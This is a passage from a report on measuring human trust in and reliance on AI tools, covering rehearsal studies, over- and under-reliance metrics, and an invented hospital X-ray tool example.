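After revising the specification, the designers should run the same scenario again with new people. The MOHICAN researchers instead made the missions harder in each of five rounds while also upgrading the assistant. Pilots' trust in the altitude and heading reminder was high in easy conditions and fell sharply when the missions became demanding. This was useful to learn, and the researchers later added a live estimate of the pilot's workload. But when difficulty and design change together, either may have caused a fall in trust, and a better design may look worse because the mission was harder.

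### Scripted breakdowns in robotic vehicles

A military experiment on robotic combat vehicles followed a strict script, with maintenance problems at set points. Researchers formed 22 teams of three from people recruited at a university and in the surrounding community, only two of whom reported any military experience. The teams carried out reconnaissance missions in the video game Minecraft. Two members of each team each controlled a vehicle, and the third coordinated them. Two hidden researchers performed the vehicles' supposedly autonomous functions, such as spotting possible infantry and zooming in on them.

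The missions had six phases of 12 to 16 minutes. In phase 3, one vehicle broke down and the other had to go to its aid. In phase 6, a vehicle could barely see ahead and the other had to lead it to safety. After each phase, the operators rated their agreement with "I can rely on my RCV" (robotic combat vehicle) from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3: breakdown | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6: poor vision |
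|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 6.23 | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
| Blue 2 | 6.55 | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |

Trust in the tool fell at the breakdown and returned to its earlier level by phase 5. Ratings of the team as a whole stayed between about 6.2 and 6.7 throughout, so researchers would have missed the change if they had asked only about the team. A designer should likewise ask about the tool, and preferably about the specific task it has started to do badly.

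In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down belonged to Blue 2, yet Blue 1's rating fell further. The researchers suggest that Blue 1 thought less of the vehicles after having to detour for a rescue. They concluded that only Blue 1 had lost trust, but their overall analysis found no reliable evidence that the two operators' ratings had changed differently. The result is still a good reason to ask everyone a failure affects about their trust, including people whose own equipment is working.

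All the teams faced the faults in the same order, so the smaller fall in phase 6 might mean that poor vision was a milder problem, as the researchers suggest, or that people had learned from the breakdown that a fault didn't have to ruin the mission. Reversing the order for half the teams would have helped separate these explanations. The ratings also came at the end of each phase, too late to show what information an operator lacked when the vehicle stopped.

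### A chatbot with a hidden researcher

These breakdowns are obvious, but a flawed chatbot answer may look just like a good one. In *CRiDiT*, the September 2026 testbed described earlier, participants used a real language model while a hidden researcher sometimes altered their prompts to introduce flaws, corrections or explanations. The testbed estimates both the chatbot's trustworthiness and the participant's trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

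One session, by a participant with no legal training working on a legal task, went as follows:

| Step | What the researcher did | Chatbot's trustworthiness | Participant's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.925 | 0.658 |
| 3 | Introduced a flaw | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.730 | 0.876 |
| 5 | Introduced another flaw | 0.492 | 0.876 |
| 6 | Nothing | 0.492 | 0.650 |
| 8 | Corrected the answer | 0.730 | 0.695 |
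| 9 | Added an explanation | 0.730 | 0.650 |
| 10 | Nothing | 0.730 | 0.737 |

Both times the chatbot's score fell, the participant's trust score stayed the same. The software causes part of this apparent over-trust, because it lowers the chatbot's score before the participant sees the flawed answer but updates the trust score only after the participant has rated that answer. The reaction to a flaw therefore appears one step later.

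With this delay taken into account, trust fell from 0.876 to 0.650 after the flaw at step 5, so the participant probably noticed it. Trust rose after the flaw at step 3. It fell slightly even after the correction at step 8, because the participant found an inconsistency in the corrected answer. Anyone running a rehearsal should record separately when the fault begins, when the participant sees it and when they respond.

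Across all 144 logged steps, trust didn't change after 16 of 25 such drops, even allowing for the delay. Some of those participants may have missed the flaw, while others may have decided it didn't matter. They said they would accept incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not errors in calculations or sources. The researcher decided how serious each flaw was, so the chatbot's score is a judgement and doesn't measure the quality of its answers.

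For a designer, the participants' comments are more useful than the scores. They repeatedly said they judged answers by their reasoning and sources, especially in the legal and financial tasks. One said the misuse of precise legal terms "destroys trust". A team building a legal assistant could conclude that users need to see the source of each claim, and test this in the next rehearsal.

*CRiDiT* also shows why the timing of a researcher's actions should be fixed in advance. Eight of the 21 corrections and explanations came within two steps of a fall in the participant's trust, which suggests that the researcher was responding to signs of trouble. Any recovery in trust that followed might have happened without the researcher's action.

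### A script for the X-ray tool

The invented hospital doesn't need a researcher to make up errors, because it has already run its past cases through both versions of the tool. The designers choose 80 stored images with known answers and replay the tool's real outputs on them. Each clinician has 90 minutes and earns points as described above.

| Images (invented) | What happens | Pause and ask | Need it might expose |
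|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Usual scanner, version 1. The tool gets 28 right and two wrists wrong | After 20: "Where do you expect the tool to go wrong?" | New staff need to hear about wrists |
| 31–40 | Portable scanner. "Not analysed: portable scanner" replaces the result, except on image 38, whose file doesn't name the scanner. There the tool shows a wrong answer | At 31: "What has the tool found here?" | A way to tell "not read" from "no fracture", and to recognise a portable image if the file doesn't name the scanner |
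| 41–50 | Usual scanner, version 1. Results return | After 45: "Is the tool working normally?" | A sign that the tool is back on |
| Between 50 and 51 | The notice gives version 2's accuracy on portable and ankle images and opens the trial | "What will you do differently?" | A plain instruction for each type of image |
| 51–60 | Portable scanner, version 2. The clinician records her reading before seeing the tool's. The tool gets nine right | At the first disagreement: "What happens now?" | The name of a colleague who can settle it before the patient leaves |
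| 61–80 | Usual scanner, version 2. "Check ankle result" appears on 12 ankles, two of them wrong. The tool gets the other eight images right | After 75: "Is the ankle message worth reading?" | The error rate, or a count of the errors that checks have caught |

In a comparison script, all 80 images come from the usual scanner, version 1 stays in use, and the pauses come at the same places. The designers randomly assign clinicians to the two scripts. They also run both scripts without pauses.

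Suppose five clinicians go through the main script. At image 31, three think the tool has crashed and look for a way to restart it. One asks whether it has been misreading portable images until now. At image 38, four accept the tool's answer because they had learned over the previous seven images that the software always flags portable images.

The designers add "The tool is switched off for these images" below the message, with a link to a short explanation that the tool has never read portable images at this hospital. They also have the software withhold a result whenever the file doesn't name the scanner, a case the original requirement didn't cover. Then they run the same script with five new clinicians.

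Some results will need to be interpreted cautiously because the rehearsal shows the ankle message more often than clinicians would see it at work. It appears on 12 of the 20 images in the last part of the script, compared with about one in eight on the ward. Clinicians may therefore tire of it sooner in the rehearsal, although they will see it for months on the ward.

### Where rehearsals mislead

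People who take part in a test of an AI system expect it to go wrong, and each error they see may make them more watchful. In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto consider deliberately showing errors to evaluators to make them suspicious of a system they might otherwise over-trust. A designer who wants to know how people react to an unexpected fault therefore gets only one reliable observation from each participant. Reactions to later faults are better evidence of how well participants cope once they are on guard. The designer can truthfully describe the session as a test of new reading software, without mentioning trust, and explain the staged faults afterwards.

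Staged errors may also look unlike real ones, and some teams stage none. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, cite a review that found deliberate errors in only 3.7% of Wizard-of-Oz studies with robots. To see whether designers could imitate an AI's mistakes, they asked ten design students who had worked with machine learning to play the image-recognition system of a smart kitchen counter. The students watched a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls, and for each ingredient they chose a right or wrong label and a confidence score. They did this twice, aiming for 50% accuracy and then 70%.

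The students averaged 59% and 69%, fairly close to the targets, but they chose errors that made sense to a person. They often confused similar ingredients, such as sugar and salt, and made only three "wild" errors in 240 predictions, such as mistaking sugar for a carrot. They got coconut oil wrong 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, apparently because some didn't know what it looked like. They also tended to give higher confidence to correct answers, while a real model can assign equally high confidence to wrong ones.

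A rehearsal run this way would make the confidence display look more useful than it is, because users could spot the errors from the scores. It would also leave out the bizarre mistakes that the students expected to frustrate users most. Jansen and Colombo suggest setting the number of errors of each type beforehand and letting the software place them at random. But if the errors were spread at random over all the images, users would have no pattern to learn, and so there would be no calibration point. The designers should set a separate error rate for each condition, such as each scanner, and randomise only within it.

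The method also works only if the hidden person knows the right answer immediately, and a designer looking at an X-ray would not. Replay avoids both problems once a model exists.

Introducing flaws into a working model has a different drawback. For the planned flaws to stand out, *CRiDiT*'s researchers had to choose tasks simple enough for the chatbot to do well otherwise. Users therefore didn't experience how a chatbot ordinarily handles one request well and the next poorly. Harder tasks would restore that variation, but the researchers wouldn't know exactly when performance had dropped.

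Short sessions can't show *complacency*, the gradual loss of vigilance in people who work with a system that is nearly always right. MOHICAN's simulations lasted about an hour, the robotic vehicle sessions took about three, and *CRiDiT*'s participants averaged fewer than ten steps each. The Patriot crews' trust in automatic mode came partly from a war fought 12 years earlier. If clinicians catch an error in a rehearsal, the designers know that they can catch it when alert, but learn little about whether they would catch it on the thousandth image. The hospital could repeat the rehearsal with the same clinicians after six months of ordinary use to see whether they still check the ankles.

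Finally, a scripted AI may be more consistent than the released product, because a script always gives the same answer to the same request, whereas a language model's answers vary. Participants may learn a rule, such as "check long letters", that always works in the rehearsal but only sometimes at work. A team testing a tool that summarises discharge letters could have the tool summarise each letter 20 times and show different participants different summaries. If the vendor then replaces the model, the team should collect new summaries and rehearse again.

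## Measuring whether reliance changed as it should

After a rehearsal, the designers have a record of which of the tool's readings each clinician accepted and which she overrode. From this they have to work out whether clinicians changed their reliance in the right direction, far enough and soon enough, and whether more images were read correctly.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually start with two error rates:

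$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

Both over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured, because a cue that made people reject all of the AI's advice would eliminate over-reliance. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

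Suppose the invented hospital considers a milder alternative to switching the tool off for portable images. It leaves the tool on and shows a cue that the tool often misreads them. The designers try this on 100 portable images, of which the tool reads 72 correctly:

| Condition (invented) | Right readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
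| Tool, no cue | 68 of 72 | 21 of 28 | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| Tool with cue | 60 of 72 | 8 of 28 | 29% | 17% | 80% |
| Clinician alone | about 61 of 72 | about 4 of 28 | 15% | 15% | 85% |

The clinician in the last row never sees the tool's answer but still agrees with it on many images. Her figures are based on the assumption that her errors are unrelated to the tool's.

The accuracy column assumes that clinicians correct every wrong reading they reject and lose every right one they reject. This holds if an image either shows a fracture or doesn't, so that rejecting one answer means giving the other. It fails if a clinician can reject a wrong reading and then mark the wrong bone herself. With $r$ for the tool's reliability, $O$ for over-reliance and $U$ for under-reliance, the assumption gives

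$$\text{accuracy} = r(1-U) + (1-r)(1-O).$$

The cue prevents 13 wrong acceptances but also 8 right ones, for a net gain of 5. Over-reliance falls by more than half, and the team does better than the tool alone at 72%. But clinicians would do better still without the tool, so the hospital should keep it switched off for these images.

### What the right change looks like

A good score on these two rates depends on what the clinician ought to be doing. On the earlier figures, checking corrects 60% of the tool's errors and overturns 2% of its right answers, so the three possible actions would score as follows:

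| What she should do (invented) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 100% | 0% | $r$ |
| Check its answers | 40% | 2% | $0.60 + 0.38r$ |
| Read alone | 15% | 15% | 85% |

A clinician who follows the tool on every image from the usual scanner gets the worst possible over-reliance score, because she accepts all of its errors, even though following it is her best choice there. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes this problem and calls the usual approach *outcome-graded*, since each acceptance is judged by how the case turned out. The paper favors *strategy-graded* reliance, where accepting is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

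Strategy-grading suits calibration points because that expectation changes there. Designers can calculate how much each rate changes across the point, $O_{after} - O_{before}$ and $U_{after} - U_{before}$, and compare the results with the changes that the right action would produce. When a clinician goes from the usual scanner to the portable one under version 1, over-reliance should fall by 85 percentage points and under-reliance should rise by 15. When version 2 arrives and she goes from reading portable images alone to checking the tool's answers, under-reliance should fall from 15% to 2%, while over-reliance may rise from 15% to 40%. A team that required over-reliance to fall at every calibration point would reject a design that handled this improvement correctly.

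Some of the change in reliance may have causes other than the calibration point. If over-reliance falls by 50 points in the main script and by 10 in the comparison script, only the 40-point difference can be attributed to the calibration point.

The team measures speed by counting the affected outputs a person sees before her behaviour shifts. It can date the shift to the start of the first run of five cases in which she does the right thing at least four times. Someone who checks one image in five at random would do this in fewer than 1% of runs of five. The team should report the median count and rank anyone who never shifts as slower than everyone who does.

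### Recording the person's own answer first

A clinician who accepts an AI's reading may have followed the tool or reached the same answer herself. To separate these, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right and their first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

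Suppose another group of the hospital's clinicians record their own readings first, again on 100 portable images under version 1. Clinician and tool are both right on 61, only the clinician on 24, only the tool on 11, and neither on 4. In the 35 disagreements, the clinicians switch to the tool's answer 12 times, and 5 of those switches are correct. Relative AI reliance is 5/11, or 45%, and relative self-reliance is 17/24, or 71%. The clinicians end with 83 correct readings, two fewer than if they had ignored the tool.

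Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, and found that people accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time. They rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues analyse these rates with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong ($d'$) from how reluctant they are to take any advice ($c$). If $H$ is the share of right opposing advice that people take, $F$ the share of wrong opposing advice, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

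$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The pooled rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63. The invented clinicians have the same $d'$ and a lower $c$ of 0.33, so they take advice more readily but are no better at recognising when it is good. A cue that names the scanner is the same on every portable image, so it can make clinicians warier of all of them, which raises $c$, but it can't help them identify which ones the tool has misread. A cue that varies from image to image could raise $d'$.

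*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar split, based on how much each kind of mistake reduces performance. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, here 12 of 35. Someone who knew all the answers would switch 11 times and finish with 96 correct readings. Someone who had to switch 12 times but could choose the best 12 would finish with 95. The invented clinicians therefore lose one correct reading by switching too often (*reliance loss*) and 12 by switching on the wrong images (*discrimination loss*). Nobody could reach 96 without knowing the answers, so 12 is an upper limit on the discrimination loss.

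Separating how often people follow the AI from when they follow it can change the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm. Another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of teamwork because the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat almost every group.

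For this reason, Guo and colleagues compare the team with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Berger and colleagues suggest a harder comparison, in which the person and the AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. This procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. If everyone's errors were unrelated, it would be right on about 91% of the invented portable images and need a second clinician for 35 in 100. But in the real datasets, the second person sided with the AI in about half of the disagreements where the AI was wrong.

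### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals

Designers can also ask people how much they trust the tool, or record their physical reactions to it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) sorts existing measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological types, and relates each type to a different part of trust.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness | Use at a calibration point |
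|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Trust, as a person reports it | Interrupts the work; ratings don't translate into success rates | Before the change, soon after it and after recovery |
| Behaviour | Reliance | Workload and time pressure affect it too | On every case |
| Heart rate, eye movements and similar signals | Arousal and attention, moment by moment | The same signal can mean distrust, effort or stress | To find moments worth asking about |

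*Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questionnaires without validating them. Beltrão et al. (2026) explain how to interpret a validated one, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, and encourage teams to use it at several stages as people learn about a system. Mehrotra and colleagues found that a third of the studies they reviewed measured trust at a single point, which can't show whether it changed. About 40% of the papers relied on questionnaires and similar self-reports, 26% on behaviour and 20% on both.

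Even a validated trust score is hard to compare with reliability, since a rating of five out of seven doesn't mean the person expects the tool to be right 71% of the time. A team can add a more specific question, such as "How many of the next ten portable images will the tool read correctly?" The answer is a direct estimate of $P_{trust}$, which the team can compare with the tool's measured accuracy.

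People may report less trust in an AI without relying on it less. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain decisions and found that reported trust often fell without a matching fall in reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell modestly after the AI made errors, and reliance fell less. In another experiment, raising the risk changed people's stated trust more than their reliance. The evidence is thin, because the review covers only six studies and only Klingbeil's deliberately introduced AI errors. Still, it is a good reason not to approve a warning just because people say it made them more careful.

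One explanation, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, is that people also rely on a system to save time and reduce their workload. Measuring both trust and reliance can therefore help a designer choose a remedy. If clinicians expect the tool to misread about two ankles in ten but still sign off on its results without checking them, they have understood the message but may lack the time to act on it. If they expect it to read all ten correctly, the message hasn't reached them.

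### Measuring calibration by what it costs

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, by Henrique and Santos, offers a measure of past decisions and an indicator for the next one. The measure adds up the rewards a team missed:

$$T = \sum_t \left(\text{best possible reward}_t - \text{reward obtained}_t\right).$$

If each correct reading earns one point, $T$ is the number of errors. In the invented test it would be 25 without the cue, 20 with it and 15 for clinicians alone. Henrique and Santos interpret $T$ as the loss from miscalibrated trust, but it also counts images that both the clinician and the tool misread, and changing how much the clinician trusted the tool could not have prevented those errors.

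The indicator uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns from experience which choice brings the highest reward in a given situation. It takes in the facts of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the team's provisional decision, and uses them to estimate the best answer. It marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate and one to distrust if it doesn't. It then receives the reward and updates itself.

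Henrique and Santos tested this on recorded decisions about speed dating, colonoscopy, and the risk that defendants would break their release terms. In the colonoscopy data, 21 specialists had diagnosed lesions from 504 videos before and after seeing an AI's opinion. With scores converted from points to accuracy, the specialists were right about 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Following the indicator's estimates would have given 96% accuracy.

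That figure probably overstates how well the method works. It comes from the best of three algorithms, and another of the three would have reached only about 75%. Each lesion also appears about 17 times in the data, so the algorithm may have learned to recognise lesions whose answers it had already seen. No doctor saw the indicator while making a decision. The indicator also requires quick feedback on whether each decision was right, which the invented hospital often can't provide.

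Goroza and colleagues propose measuring trust, reliance and the system's capability on *ratio scales*, which have a true zero, so that 60 means twice as much as 30. They designed a game in which a player and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. The belt moves at a speed that lets the player alone sort 80% of the pieces. The player decides what share of the work to give Otto, can change it at any time, and rates her trust in Otto after every 20 pieces. Otto's capability is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the round. Goroza and colleagues plan to recruit about 100 people and have not yet published results.

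Sharing out work in this way gives a finer measure than accepting or rejecting single answers. Trust, as an estimate of success, should equal the tool's reliability, but reliance usually should not. For example, the version 1 tool is right on 72% of portable images, while the clinician is right on 85% if she never follows it. If she matched her reliance to the tool's reliability by following it on a random 72% of these images, she would be right on about 76%.

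### When there is no right answer to compare with

All these measures require knowing which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this makes trust calibration a poor general standard for decisions made with AI. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. She follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the usual measures, she relied on the AI appropriately because its answer was correct. But nobody had asked whether she needed the shortest path or should have turned back.

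Benk and Sokol distinguish *small-world* problems, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known, from *large-world* problems, where some of them are unknown or still changing. They accept that trust calibration is useful for small-world problems, but object that researchers turn large-world decisions into small-world ones to measure them. An AI may also change what its users want, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

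The best reply comes from the framework of Guo and colleagues, which requires a team to state its assumptions by writing down the possible answers, the information available and the value of each outcome. If the team can't do this, reliance is the wrong test for that decision. Benk and Sokol anticipate part of this reply and object that the framework works only when the problem is already settled. They are right, but the measures are still valid for settled problems. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture is settled enough, because experts can re-read the image and later scans can confirm the answer. Whether a frail patient should have surgery depends on what she wants from the rest of her life, so a clinician who accepts an AI's recommendation to operate can't be scored as right or wrong in the same way. The hospital could still measure reliance on the AI for the facts behind that decision, such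 as whether there is a fracture, and separately review whether the clinician discussed the alternatives with the patient.

Language models make the practical problem worse because people use them for so many tasks. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can design a separate outcome measure for each task, and recommends also studying how people behave during the conversation. *Offloading Score* (2026) compares how people work with and without AI. Its score predicted users' later understanding better than older reliance measures did, but only weakly. The correlation was −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, compared with −0.101 for the best older measure. Some people who were using the AI to learn relied on it heavily and still understood the material well.

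### Acceptance criteria a test team could write down

A team should set its pass marks before the test, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure improved. General warning signs make poor pass marks because they can be absent even when relying on the tool makes decisions worse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The results for the portable-image cue show neither sign. Clinicians accepted 68% of readings from a tool that was 72% accurate, and they accepted right readings far more often than wrong ones, but they would have done better without the tool.

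The invented team instead bases its criteria on what good checking would score, with some allowance for error. Both calibration points concern version 2:

| Criterion (invented) | Ankles, with the "Check ankle result" prompt | Portable images, after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings accepted | At most 50%, and at least 30 points below clinicians without the prompt | At most 50% |
| Right readings rejected | At most 5% | At most 5%, down from about 15% |
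| Speed | Half of clinicians shift within 5 affected images | Half shift within 10 |
| Final accuracy | 95% interval entirely above 85% | 95% interval entirely above 85% |
| Other images | Right readings rejected rise by no more than 2 points | The same |

Version 1 made no errors on ankles, so there is no earlier over-reliance to measure. The team therefore compares version 2 with the ankle prompt to version 2 without a prompt. The last row shows whether clinicians have become suspicious of the tool in all cases.

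If clinicians check as well as expected, they should be right on about 92% of ankle images and 95% of portable ones. It would take about 200 ankle readings and about 90 portable readings to have an 80% chance of showing that the team's accuracy is above 85%. Version 2 alone is right on 91% of portable images, and showing that the team does better would take about 440 portable readings.

Measuring over-reliance takes more data than these totals imply, because only the tool's errors count towards it. Those 90 portable readings would include about eight errors, and if clinicians accepted four of them, the 95% interval for over-reliance would run from 22% to 78%. In the test of the cue, the 28 errors were enough to show that over-reliance had fallen, with intervals of 57–87% without the cue and 15–47% with it. But the rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting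 a difference that small takes about 1,100 readings in each group.

These numbers also hold only if the readings are independent, which they aren't if a few people supply most of them. Suppose five clinicians read 20 images each, and two readings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 100 readings then carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Recruiting more clinicians helps more than giving each one more images. Participants should also be people who do the job, but 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people.

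### What to keep measuring after release

The hospital can't calculate over-reliance from everyday work, because it rarely knows at the time which readings were wrong, but it can count how often clinicians change the tool's answer. If they check ankles as expected, they should correct 60% of the 17% of readings that are wrong and wrongly overturn 2% of the rest, changing about 12% of ankle results in total. For portable images under version 2, they should change about 7%. If clinicians change only 2% of ankle results six months later, they have probably stopped checking, unless the vendor has fixed the ankle errors. The hospital should keep a separate count for each version and have experts re-read a sample of images to find out which explanation is right.

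Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct test, the *reliance drill*, in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. The organisation deliberately puts mistakes into the AI's output to see whether users notice, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues recommend assessing the risks first, checking afterwards that no harm was done, and debriefing users so that they don't become too suspicious of the system. The invented hospital could avoid risk to patients by using stored images in a training session. The drill should include portable images that version 2 reads correctly, because a clinician who rejects everything would score well if every reading were wrong.

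The hospital should also have clinicians read some images without the tool every year. Berger and colleagues cite concerns that people may lose skills as they come to depend on AI, and the clinicians' own accuracy sets the break-even reliability. If their accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, version 2 would be more accurate than they are on ankles without having improved.
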